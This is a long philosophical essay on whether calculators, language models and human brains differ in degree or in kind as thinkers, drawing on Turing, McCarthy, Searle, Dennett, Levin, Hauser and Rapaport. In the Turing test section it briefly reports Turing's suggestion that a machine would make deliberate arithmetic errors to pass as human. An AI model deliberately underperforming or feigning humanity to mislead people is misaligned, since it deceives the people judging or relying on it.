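# Do a calculator, a large language model and a human brain differ in degree or in kind as thinkers?

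## The question and the two main answers

A pocket calculator, a large language model and a human brain can each add 36 and 59 and get 95. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the three differ in degree or in kind as thinkers. One view is that they differ in degree, with the calculator thinking a little, the language model more and the person most. The opposing view is that they differ in kind, because at least one of the two machines does not think at all, no matter how many sums it gets right.

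A calculator is a small electronic device with circuits that carry out fixed arithmetical procedures on the digits a user keys in.

A large language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values) that engineers train to predict the next piece of text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how the model processes a passage. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then revises each list in the light of the earlier text, so the numbers for "bat" may lose their animal features if "baseball" has already appeared. Finally, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions, and some models also learn to work through a problem in writing before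 they answer.

The human brain consists of billions of nerve cells that exchange electrical and chemical signals. It learns throughout life, inside a body it must also control, and arithmetic is a small part of what it does.

### Thinking, consciousness and moral standing

"Thinking" has no agreed definition. Melanie Mitchell, who studies artificial intelligence and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, told WBUR's *Brainwaves* that it is not really a scientific term and that its meaning has shifted over time, often in response to AI. Many people once took thinking to be conscious, step-by-step logic, and the first AI researchers built programs that worked this way. The programs worked poorly on real problems, and people's idea of thinking changed as a result.

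Consciousness is a separate matter. A system is conscious if it has experiences, such as pain or the look of red. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) assumes that thinking can occur without consciousness. The British mathematician Alan Turing took a similar view in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He granted that consciousness is mysterious but doubted that anyone had to solve the mystery before asking whether machines think. Some philosophers hold that thinking requires experience. They need to argue for that connection, and proving that calculators feel nothing would not establish it.

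Moral standing is a separate matter from thinking. A being has moral standing if its welfare counts for its own sake, and many people grant it to newborn babies and dogs, though neither can do arithmetic. A machine might reason well but have no welfare. The American philosopher Mortimer Adler separated the two matters in the title of his 1967 book on human beings and animals, *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*. Economos (1968) replied to the book in *Identity and "The Difference"*, which discussed the difference but left its moral consequences for another occasion.

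The abilities that people treat as decisive have also changed, as the philosopher Larry Hauser remarks in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005), an exchange with the computer scientist William Rapaport. Older writers denied minds to animals because animals cannot do things like calculate. Many recent writers deny minds to computers, which can calculate, because computers lack the emotions and senses that animals have.

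### Degree, kind, threshold and profile

Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it. Adler (2020), in *Intellect*, gives the example of two airport runways, one longer than the other. Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks. Triangles differ in kind from circles because they have angles, and vertebrates differ in kind from invertebrates because they have backbones. One such property is enough, and finding more only makes the observer surer. Things that differ in kind can also differ in degree in any number of ways, so a list of properties that people and calculators share does not refute the claim that they differ in kind.

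The definition is easier to meet than it seems. Economos points out that, by this standard, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Saying that a person and a calculator differ in kind therefore means little until someone names the property and explains why it matters.

Two things can also differ in kind when the same word names a different property in each. A lamp and a student can both be bright, but nobody asks which is brighter. If "thinks" names one property in humans and another in machines, there is no common quantity to compare.

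Two further possibilities lie between a plain difference in degree and a plain difference in kind. One is a threshold, a point at which a continuous increase produces a new property. Water heated in an open pan at sea level gets steadily hotter until it boils at about 100 °C. A person can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale vapour, yet the three states come from different amounts of molecular motion. Adler calls such a difference in kind "superficial", because an underlying difference in degree explains it. He calls a difference in kind "radical" if no underlying difference in degree could explain it, and he hesitated to offer any example from the physical world or from living things other than humans.

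Turing suggested that minds might have a threshold too. His comparison was an atomic pile, an early form of nuclear reactor. In a small pile each incoming neutron sets off a disturbance that dies away; past a critical size the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. An idea that enters a mind might likewise prompt fewer than one further idea on average, or more than one. The arithmetic shows how sharp the change can be. If each idea prompts *r* others on average, and *r* is below 1, the expected total is

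1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*).

The expected total is 2 ideas when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *r* reaches 1, the expected total is infinite, even though *r* has risen smoothly. Turing guessed that most human minds, like those of animals, fall below this threshold, and he asked whether anyone could build a machine that rose above it. He therefore did not place the threshold between people and machines. He did not claim that the comparison was a convincing argument.

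The other possibility is a profile, a set of several abilities that no single scale can rank. A sprinter runs faster than a weightlifter but lifts less, so to rank them someone has to decide how many kilograms a tenth of a second is worth. That decision is unnecessary only when one athlete does at least as well in every event and better in some. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes current language models as having such a profile. It says they can generalize systematically, learn from examples in the text they are given and reason in several steps, but lack a body, continuous learning while in use and a stable internal state. A calculator beats most people at long division but can do almost nothing else. On this view, "which thinks more?" may have no answer for some pairs of systems, even if each ability comes in degrees.

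### The gradient argument

The gradient argument concludes that simple computing devices think slightly and more capable ones think more, with no point at which thinking begins. It comes in two versions with different premises. The quantity version treats thinking as something a device can have a small amount of:

1. To think is to exercise mental abilities, such as adding, remembering or drawing a conclusion.
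2. The more of these abilities a system has, and the more powerful they are, the more it thinks.
3. A calculator has at least one of them, because it adds.
4. A language model has many more, and a person has more still.
5. Therefore a calculator thinks a little, a language model thinks more, and a person thinks most.

*Will AI Succeed?* quotes Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who wrote in 1995 that computers had been thinking "in smaller or bigger ways" for 35 years. Keller and Eisenmann also place cognitive capacity on a continuum and consider it a misconception to treat thought as all or nothing. Hauser defended the third premise, arguing that his pocket calculator thinks because calculating is a form of thinking.

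Rapaport, replying to Hauser, proposed a scale from minimal to maximal thinking. Minimal thinking requires at least one mental ability, so a calculator qualifies. Maximal thinking requires all or most of them, which Rapaport roughly equated with passing the Turing test, and a calculator falls far short. He agreed that a computer thinks more as it does more mental things. But he found the claim that a calculator thinks minimally unexciting, since it may depend only on how we decide to use the word "think". He supposed that people who object to the claim are objecting to the idea that a calculator thinks as they do.

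The series version needs no way of measuring thought. It relies on small steps:

1. There could be a long series of systems that starts with a calculator and ends with a system that does everything a human brain does, in which each differs only slightly from the one before.
2. The last system in the series thinks.
3. No single step is the one at which thinking begins: if a system in the series thinks, so does the system just before it.
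4. Therefore every system in the series thinks, including the calculator.

The third premise extends thinking down the series one place at a time until it reaches the calculator. Someone convinced that calculators do not think can apply the same premise in the other direction and conclude, step by step, that people do not think either. The premise alone therefore establishes only that either both ends of the series think or neither does, and another premise is needed to settle which. Descartes argued about animals from the absence of thought in the lowest cases. In a letter of 1646, which Hauser and Rapaport quote, he saw no reason to credit some animals with thought and not all of them, and he found oysters and sponges too imperfect to think, so he concluded that no animal thinks. He did not extend this reasoning to humans because he believed they stand outside the series.

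Of the views in between, belief in a threshold means rejecting the third premise of the series version, because thinking then begins at some step or over a short stretch of steps. Someone who believes in profiles rejects the second premise of the quantity version, because a count of abilities does not yield a single amount. The series version may also rely on the vagueness of the word "thinks", as a similar argument relies on the vagueness of "heap".

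### Why a right answer may not be enough

The opposing claim is that a correct answer alone does not show that the object displaying it thought. A sheet of paper printed with "36 + 59 = 95" displays the right answer, but nobody supposes that the paper worked it out. Any thinking behind the answer may have been done by someone else, such as the person who wrote the sum or designed the calculator's circuit.

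For most of history, this caution mattered less for conversation than for arithmetic, because only people could converse. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that Descartes and Turing, despite their differences, both treated the use of language as important evidence of thought. Language models weaken that link in practice. They produce long, new and appropriate replies on a wide range of subjects, and people are used to taking such replies as signs of belief and understanding, so the impression of a mind can be much stronger than the evidence for one.

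A child who writes 95 has produced the same two digits as the calculator. If the digits do not establish that the calculator thinks, they do not establish that the child does either. Anyone who makes this claim but still believes that the child thinks must therefore identify something else that the child has and the calculator lacks. In *If AI isn’t “thinking,” neither is your little brother*, the student essayist jacktlab challenges critics of language models to name conditions necessary for thinking that every language model fails and every child meets. Weak critical thinking does not qualify, because many children are weak at it too. Hauser adds that a critic must apply a proposed condition to people as strictly as to machines, and must give it up if it implies that people do not think or that nobody could ever tell whether they do.

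A principled boundary is a dividing line that rests on a stated reason and applies to people and machines alike. Those who count a calculator as a thinker also need such a boundary, because without a reason to stop there, they would have to count thermostats and paperweights as thinkers too.

Fenoglio (2026) proposes in *Asymmetric Communication* that the boundary lies in social practice. A person who asserts something commits to it, so others can challenge the claim, ask for reasons and hold the speaker to account. A language model produces sentences, but people decide whether those sentences are correct and bear the consequences. If a model wrongly answers 94, it is the user who judges the answer wrong and who pays the wrong bill. Fenoglio holds that greater capability would not change this difference, but he leaves open whether future institutions could give machines a place in the practice.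 Anyone who uses this difference as a boundary for thinking must also show that thinking requires commitment and responsibility.

### The Turing test

Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one that people could investigate. He argued that defining the words by ordinary usage would mean settling the question by opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

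Turing's substitute was a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The interrogator tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later researchers usually use a simpler version, the Turing test, which a machine passes if the interrogator cannot tell its written answers from a person's.

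In Turing's specimen dialogue, the witness is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and replies 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error there, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. The test therefore rewards resemblance to a person rather than correct arithmetic. Turing considered the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what people do. He called this objection a very strong one, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. On that reading, a pass counts in a machine's favour, but a calculator's inability to play at all does not prove that it never thinks.

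*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) presents the case for giving weight to passing the Turing test as a challenge to sceptics, who must explain why a person is intelligent but a machine that can imitate people on every topic from logic to love is not. Turing added that nobody has direct access to other people's thoughts either, and that people rely on a polite convention that everyone thinks. The philosopher Ned Block later objected that a machine could in principle pass the test by looking up stored replies.

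Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each participant talk with a person and a machine at once for five minutes and then choose the human. Participants chose GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, over the real person 73% of the time. They chose LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, 56% of the time, GPT-4o 21%, and ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, 23%. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats it as settled that leading models now routinely pass.

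Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, reports a conflicting result. The experiment followed Turing's instructions closely and set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, which suggests that a short conversation favours the machine. However, the experiment used GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so the time limit may explain only part of the difference between the two results.

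## Whether a thermostat has beliefs

A thermostat is a switch that responds to temperature. In a common mechanical type, the sensor is a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends and opens or closes an electrical contact. The device has one sensor and one switch with two positions, and its only effect is to turn the heating on or off. It can compare the room's temperature with the dial setting, but it cannot do other calculations, such as adding 36 and 59.

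Most thermostats turn the heating on at a lower temperature than they turn it off, so that it does not keep switching on and off. If the dial is set to 20 °C with a margin of one degree either way, the heating comes on at 19 °C and goes off at 21 °C. At 20 °C it may be on or off, depending on which limit the temperature reached last. The position of the switch records which limit that was, and the thermostat has no other memory.

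The best-known claim on the thermostat's behalf is that it has beliefs, which is not quite the claim that it thinks.

### McCarthy's three beliefs

The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that people can properly credit even a thermostat with beliefs. He considered such a description legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone to understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He thought ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but unnecessary, because anyone can understand a thermostat without doing so. He chose the example partly because its simplicity shows what ascribing beliefs involves, and partly to provoke people who dismissed all such talk as sloppy.

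The method starts with a rule, *B*(*s*, *p*), which holds when the machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. Since anyone can invent such a rule, McCarthy proposed criteria for telling good ones from bad. The beliefs should be fairly consistent and should change for sensible reasons, such as a new observation. They should also explain the machine's behaviour as doing what it believes will achieve its goals. If two rules explain the behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better. This last criterion gives a stone no beliefs, because beliefs wouldn't help to explain anything a stone does.

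The simplest good rule for ascribing beliefs to a thermostat gives it three: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. McCarthy also ascribed to it one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no opinions about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heating is on, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. The thermostat doesn't need the concept "too cold", because the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to the language of the person describing it.

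McCarthy admitted that ascribing beliefs to a single thermostat brings only "modest intellectual benefit". The benefit grows when several devices interact. When the upstairs of his house overheated, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A valve had stuck open, so the controller "tried" to stop the hot water but could not. Manufacturers also talk this way. McCarthy (1983) copied into his notes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warned that a control in a cold draught would "think" the whole room was cold and overheat the bed.

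McCarthy's position supports the gradient argument less than it may seem to. He denied that having beliefs is mainly a matter of complexity, because he found it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, which are more complex than thermostats. In another draft, McCarthy (1983) rejected the yes-or-no question of whether a machine has a mind and proposed considering each mental quality separately, which gives a set of qualities rather than a single amount of mind. He also noted that a thermostat does no reasoning. If thinking means exercising abilities such as adding or drawing conclusions, a device could have the three beliefs McCarthy ascribed to thermostats and still not think.

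### Searle's objection

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), by the American philosopher John Searle, is best known for the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who follows rules without understanding. In the same article, Searle specifically attacked McCarthy's claim. He wrote that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not, and that a theory that denies these facts is false.

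As it stands, Searle's claim that thermostats don't have beliefs only restates the point in dispute. McCarthy claims that they do, and listing the opposite among the facts doesn't refute him. Searle knew this, and said that he was asserting the point "without argument".

Still, an inquiry has to start with some clear cases, and a theory that contradicts them should explain something in return. Zoologists overturned the once obvious judgement that whales were fish because grouping them with mammals explained their lungs, their milk and much else. McCarthy conceded that beliefs explain almost nothing about a thermostat that its wiring does not, so his theory gives little reason to abandon the ordinary judgement that thermostats have no beliefs. That puts the burden of proof on him but does not show that he is wrong.

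Searle then argued that if thermostats have beliefs in the same sense as people, so do most machines, and "the mind is everywhere". In his view, a theory with that result could not explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, which a science of the mind is supposed to do.

McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that Searle had misunderstood him. He ascribed beliefs to a system only where that was the best way to express what someone knows about it. He thought this was sometimes true of a thermostat, but he was not claiming that all machinery, including telephones, light switches and calculators, has beliefs. For example, an adult might tell a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. McCarthy compared the thermostat to 0 and 1 in the number system. Nobody needs a theory of numbers to handle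 a set with one member, he argued, but a theory that left out 0 and 1 would be worse.

This reply answers the objection that minds would be everywhere. A theory can still distinguish between systems by attributing no beliefs to a stone, three to a thermostat and a vast number to a person. It may also attribute beliefs to a thermostat and none to a calculator, even though the calculator has more computing power. But if belief depends on how someone can best express what they know about a system, the thermostat might have beliefs for the child and none for the engineer. Searle had already insisted that the difference between the mental and the non-mental must lie in the systems themselves, because otherwise an observer could count hurricanes as minds and people as mindless.

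Searle also argues from the features of real beliefs. A belief has content and conditions under which it is true. It is supposed to fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world fits it. Beliefs can also be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational. A thermostat's states are never anxious or dogmatic, but Searle does not explain why every believer must be capable of such beliefs.

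It is harder to show that a thermostat's state can be true or false, as a belief can. If someone holds a candle under a thermostat in a cold room, it enters its "too hot" state, which looks like a false belief. The metal strip has responded normally to the air around it, though, and the state counts as an error only because people installed the device to track the room's temperature. Searle says that people metaphorically attribute intentionality, the property of being about something, to tools because tools extend their users' purposes. On this view, the thermostat's state has only derived meaning, which comes from its users.

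Searle accepted that mental abilities come in degrees. He understood English well, French less well and German less still. But he held that his adding machine understood nothing, just as he understood no Chinese. A property that comes in degrees can be entirely absent from some things, so the existence of degrees does not by itself show that a thermostat has beliefs, even to a small degree.

### What the intentional stance adds

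In *True Believers*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) tried to show how belief could depend on interpretation without being merely a matter of the observer's opinion. He described three ways of predicting what a system will do. With the physical stance, an observer uses the system's material and the laws of physics. With the design stance, the observer ignores the material and assumes the system will work as designed, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. With the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

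Dennett claims that any system really is a believer if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but its success does not depend on their choice. He illustrated this with imaginary Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares and foresee each motion of his fingers on the telephone. They miss a real pattern if they do not also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. That pattern appears only when someone describes the broker as wanting to buy shares.

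Attributing beliefs to an object has to do more than predict its behaviour correctly. Crediting a lectern with a desire to stay at the centre of the civilized world, and a belief that it is already there, correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett rejected this case because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing, and the beliefs and desires added no predictive power.

The same test is awkward for the thermostat. Suppose that the room cools to 18 °C while the dial stands at 20 °C. Three descriptions are available:

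- *Physical:* the strip cools and bends until it closes the contact, and current flows to the heating.
- *Design:* the thermostat turns the heating on when the temperature falls below the lower limit.
- *Intentional:* the thermostat wants the room at 20 °C, believes that it is colder and turns the heating on to warm it.

All three descriptions predict the same event. The intentional description has an advantage over the physical one in that it applies equally to an electronic thermostat with no metal strip. McCarthy made this point when he observed that the beliefs stay the same across thermostats with different mechanisms. But the design description shares this advantage, and once someone knows the rule for switching, talk of wanting and believing predicts nothing further. The physical description, however, can predict what will happen if the contact corrodes.

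The intentional stance is far more useful for people than for thermostats. In another of Dennett's examples, a woman answers the telephone and learns that her husband will be home within the hour, with his boss and a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her side of the call can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle, although no simple rule connects the sounds on the telephone with that arrival. The prediction requires no information about the route, the traffic or the driver's muscles, and it would still hold if many of those details were different.

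The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, turned this contrast into a requirement. He held that talk of beliefs and desires is justified only if it unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. An animal may chase, dig or wait in response to different sights and smells, and these episodes are connected only because each tends to bring it food. If an animal merely waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, that reflex already covers every episode, so beliefs have nothing to unite. A thermostat resembles the second animal. Bennett accepted that such justification is a matter of degree, but added that some things "fall right off the bottom end of the scale".

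Dennett agreed that an engineer can understand a thermostat fully without the intentional stance, and called the device as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. He kept it on the scale because improving it gradually ties its states more closely to the temperature of a particular room. A simple thermostat's states are barely about heat, since the same mechanism with different attachments could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. An improved one might have an eye that recognizes shivering people, an ear that hears complaints and enough knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold. It might also choose its own fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job without rebuilding it, and makes it more natural to say that its states are about the temperature of this room. Dennett found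 "no magic moment" at which real representation begins. He concluded that a thermostat and a person differ in degree, but so greatly that understanding one gives little help in understanding the other.

This is a version of the series argument, and it allows for a threshold, because belief may be absent at first and emerge over a long stretch of improvements. Dennett needs his definition of a believer to exclude that possibility, and the simple thermostat offers the least behavior to which it can be applied. For the sake of the example, Dennett was willing to grant the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, including one about whether the boiler is on, but McCarthy had denied it any opinion about that. Nothing the thermostat does could show which of them is right, whereas a similar disagreement about a person would usually lead to different predictions.

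In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), Dennett used "sorta" for partial cases, so that a simple system may sorta believe something. Psybertron's *Hold Your Definition* quotes his advice from the book that "we should quell our desire to draw lines". "Sorta" covers two kinds of case, though. A tadpole is sorta a frog because it is partway to being one, and a rubber frog is sorta a frog because it looks like one. The gradient argument works only if thermostats are like tadpoles. Searle would compare them to rubber frogs, because he took talk of their beliefs to be metaphor.

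### Levin's continuum of cognition

The biologist Michael Levin, who studies how cells cooperate to build and repair bodies, has extended the idea of degrees to cells and tissues. *Cognition all the way down* (Levin and Dennett, 2020) urges biologists to treat them as agents with goals. According to a passage of the essay quoted by Mind Matters (2020), the scale of a cognitive agent's goals is what matters. A single cell maintains conditions in a region about its own size and has little memory or foresight, while brains and whole animals can pursue larger goals. But the essay's subtitle allows that such agents may be "unthinking ones", and SelfAwarePatterns' *The beginnings of purpose* (2020) notes that Levin and Dennett do not call simple systems conscious.

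The philosopher David Chalmers also discussed thermostats in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), but he asked whether they have conscious experience rather than whether they think.

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) proposed a way to find a system's place on the continuum by experiment. He arranges systems along an "axis of persuadability", according to the most efficient means of changing what they do:

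- A mechanical clock changes its behaviour only if someone alters its parts.
- A simple self-regulating circuit has a set point, a stored target value that someone can change without knowing how the circuit will reach it.
- An animal responds to training, so a trainer can use rewards and punishments without knowing how its brain stores the lesson.
- A person can change course on hearing a good argument.

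Levin places a system along an axis according to how much prediction and control each method of dealing with it yields for the knowledge and effort it takes. A thermostat belongs with the self-regulating circuits because it can be controlled by turning its dial, but not by praise or argument. Levin warns against placing a system too far along the axis, for example by attributing "hopes and dreams" to thermostats, which would not help anyone predict or control them.

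Levin also looks for memory and learning. In Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, he cites their presence in small networks of interacting chemicals as evidence that cognition extends down to molecules. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) suggests also measuring how efficiently a living system searches through the possible solutions to a problem. A thermostat would do badly on both counts, because it does not learn from a cold winter and, with only one switch to operate, has no range of solutions to search.

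These tests improve on arguing about words because they can show that someone has put a system in the wrong place on the axis. But Levin uses "cognition" broadly, for whatever processing between perception and action lets a system respond to more than the present moment. The thermostat's memory of the last limit the temperature crossed might narrowly qualify. Thinking may require more than that, and the axis does not determine how much more. Someone could accept all of Levin's placements and still deny that a thermostat thinks, if they hold that only systems that can be trained, or only those that can be persuaded by argument, are able to think.

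## Whether a pocket calculator thinks

A pocket calculator can add 36 and 59, which a thermostat cannot, and it uses a method that a person could carry out with a pencil. The case for calling it a thinker therefore rests on its ability to add, which people count as a mental skill when a child does it. The case does not depend on whether attributing beliefs to the calculator helps anyone predict what it will do.

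### How a calculator adds 36 and 59

Many calculators store numbers in binary-coded decimal, which represents each decimal digit with four bits. A bit is a 0 or a 1, which the circuit holds as a low or a high voltage. From left to right, the four places are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 6 is 0110 (4 + 2) and 9 is 1001 (8 + 1). The calculator stores 36 as 0011 0110 and 59 as 0101 1001.

The calculator adds using gates, which are small circuits whose output voltage depends on their input voltages. An AND gate, for instance, gives a 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The gates work through the four places from right to left, combining a bit from each number with any bit carried from the place before. The result in each place is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and a 1 carries to the next place if at least two of them are.

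The circuit first adds the units, 0110 + 1001 = 1111, which is 15 and too big for one decimal digit. Four bits can form sixteen patterns, but the code uses only ten. Whenever a total exceeds nine, the circuit adds 6 (0110) to skip the six unused patterns. Here 15 + 6 = 21, or 16 + 5. The 16 overflows the four places and becomes a carry to the tens, leaving 0101, or 5, in the units.

| Digits | Binary addition | More than nine? | Digit kept | Carry |
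|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 9 | 0110 + 1001 = 1111 | Yes, so add 0110 | 0101 (5) | 1 |
| 3 + 5 + 1 | 0011 + 0101 + 1 = 1001 | No | 1001 (9) | 0 |

The calculator then lights the segments of the display that form a 9 and a 5.

Schools teach nearly the same method. A child adds 6 and 9, writes down 5, carries 1 and moves on to the tens. The child usually remembers that 6 and 9 make 15, whereas the gates work it out bit by bit. An eight-digit calculator accepts any of 100 million whole numbers, which makes 10¹⁶ possible pairs, and the circuit adds any pair with the same few gates and no list of sums.

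### Hauser's syllogism

Hauser presented his argument at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in Chicago in 1991 and published it in 1993, together with Rapaport's comments. In the exchange between Hauser and Rapaport, the calculator goes by the name of Cal:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore Cal thinks.

Both premises look obvious and the conclusion looks false, so at least one of these impressions must be wrong. Hauser uses "calculating" to mean doing arithmetic and "thinking" to mean having at least some mental properties, such as seeing, believing or wanting. He claims that anything that calculates thinks, but he doesn't claim the converse. His cat, Mary Jane, knows where her food bowl is and often wants to go out, but she can't add.

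"Calculating" could also mean computing in general, or following any program. Rapaport sets that reading aside, noting that he knew of nobody who held that all computing is thinking. Many cognitive scientists assume the reverse, that all thinking is computing, which still allows a great deal of computing to involve no thought.

Rapaport counts anything that executes a procedure for calculating as calculating, and found it hard to see what else Cal could be doing. Someone might object that only the person calculates, using Cal as a tool. That seems right about an abacus, where the user moves every bead and has to know when to carry. With a calculator, the user presses six keys, including plus and equals, and the circuit does the carrying.

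An argument of this valid form fails if a word changes meaning partway through. Banks lend money, and the Thames has two banks, but the banks of the Thames do not lend money. Hauser reads most objections as attempts to find such a shift in "calculates". On this reading, Cal calculates only in a thin sense, because its arithmetic lacks some feature of real calculation. Rapaport reads the same objections as attacks on the first premise, so that Cal does calculate but calculating need not be thinking. On both readings, a critic has to name the missing feature. Hauser considers consciousness, autonomy, intentionality and unity as candidates.

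### Consciousness, autonomy and the rule of equal application

According to the objection from consciousness, real calculation involves conscious experience, which a calculator lacks. Hauser replies that people cannot observe whether anyone or anything else is conscious. If they had to detect consciousness before crediting others with thought, they would have to doubt whether their neighbours think. They do not seriously doubt this, so they cannot be judging by consciousness.

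This reply relies on Hauser's rule that a critic must apply the same criterion to people and machines, and must drop a criterion if nobody could tell whether people meet it. Hauser adds that applying a criterion only to machines assumes the conclusion.

The demand for even application is hard to dispute. The demand that people be able to check for the feature is more doubtful, because what something is can differ from how people recognize it. Doctors recognized measles by its rash for centuries before anyone could detect the virus, but it was a viral infection all along. A critic might similarly hold that thought requires consciousness, even though people recognize thinkers by what they say and do.

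The critic also has better evidence about her neighbours than about calculators. She knows that she is conscious and that other people have the same kind of brain, grew up in much the same way and wince when they burn themselves. A calculator resembles her in none of these respects. She can therefore apply the same criterion to both and reach different verdicts, without doubting that other people have minds. Hauser's reply does not refute her, but she still has to show that calculation without experience is not thinking.

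Rapaport regards felt qualities as side effects of how a particular system carries out a process, so another system might carry out the same process without them. He imagines adding two numbers in his head while also adding them on a calculator. These are two processes, and at least the one in his head has a subjective side. If he had never learnt to add but knew which keys to press, he would still be adding by pressing them, although he could truthfully say that he did not know how to add.

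The objection from autonomy is that computers "can only do what we tell them". Hauser asks how anyone knows that people are different. If the evidence is an inner sense of freedom, nobody has that evidence about anyone else, and the problem of other minds returns. If it is not evidence, people have no grounds for believing even in their own autonomy. The critic would need to show that some human acts are free in a very strong sense and that no act of a computer could be.

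Rapaport adds that the objection that a machine's physical make-up limits what it can do applies equally to people. The objection that calculators are predictable is not quite accurate. On many models, entering a number, pressing × and then pressing = repeatedly produces higher and higher powers of the number. Manuals often omit this feature, and it may not have been put there on purpose. This shows that a calculator can surprise its owner, but not that it can choose which keys to respond to, so it answers only the crudest version of the objection.

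### Dretske and the meaning of numerals

A calculator operates on numerals, which are signs for numbers, rather than on numbers themselves. The objection from intentionality, roughly as Searle put it, is that these signs mean something only to the people who use the machine. Hauser suspects that this repeats the objection from consciousness. If a numeral means 95 to a child and nothing to the calculator, and no outward test could ever reveal the difference, the critic seems to be appealing to inner experience again.

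In *Machines and the Mental*, the American philosopher Fred Dretske (1985) proposed an observable difference between computers and people. He denied that pocket calculators really add, and he thought the denial mattered because once any machine has even this one mental ability, "the barriers between mind and machine have been breached". As Hauser reports the argument, computers lack a causal connection between their symbols and the things those symbols stand for. The sight or sound of a dog can make a person think of dogs, but it has no such effect on the symbol "dog" in a computer programmed with the rule that every dog is an animal.

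Dretske did not think such connections were rare or peculiar to brains. According to the Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi course notes *Robot Intentionality III*, he granted Searle's main point, that shuffling symbols by rule does not produce meaning, and then asked what an engineer would have to add. He thought an ordinary compass from a hardware shop was one part with meaning of its own, because the needle's position depends on the direction of north whether or not anyone looks at it.

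A thermostat can't add, but it meets that standard better than a calculator does. Its metal strip responds directly to the temperature of the room. A calculator has hardly any such connection to the world, because it receives 36 and 59 only as key presses, whether they stand for apples, pounds or nothing. In a doctoral thesis, Aguilera objects that criteria such as Dretske's apply to artefacts that nobody has good reason to credit with minds. The objection has force against anyone who thinks a connection to the world is sufficient for a mind, but a critic of calculators need only claim that it is necessary.

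Hauser attacks that weaker claim with the case of Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in early childhood. If a word has meaning for someone only when sights or sounds can call it up, then many words in Keller's books meant little or nothing to her, though they meant something to her readers. Hauser finds this absurd. A person blind from birth can know that red is a colour, that fire engines are red, and that colour is to sight roughly what pitch is to hearing.

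Rapaport replies that Keller did have causal connections with the world, through touch. She could learn some words by handling things and others by their relation to those words. Her case refutes the demand that every word have its own perceptual connection, but she did not use language without any such connections. Hauser concedes that a speaker may need them for some words. Rapaport later went further, arguing in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (2007) that a computer could come to understand language as she did, by relating symbols to other symbols.

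Numerals are a harder case for Dretske than "dog", because nobody has seen or touched the number two. A defender of his view might say that "2" means two for someone who can apply it correctly in counting. Hauser accepts that this could be right but thinks the condition is easy to meet. A person floating in the dark with no sensation of the outside world could still count her breaths, or how many times she carried while doing a sum in her head. He claims that Cal, too, can count key presses and repetitions of its own operations.

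Rapaport denies that a mere pocket calculator can do this. On many models, however, entering 0 + 1 and pressing = repeatedly makes the display read 1, 2, 3 and so on. The display then depends on how many times something has happened, which is the sort of connection that Dretske asked for. The connection is weak, because the user sets it up and it plays no part in adding 36 and 59.

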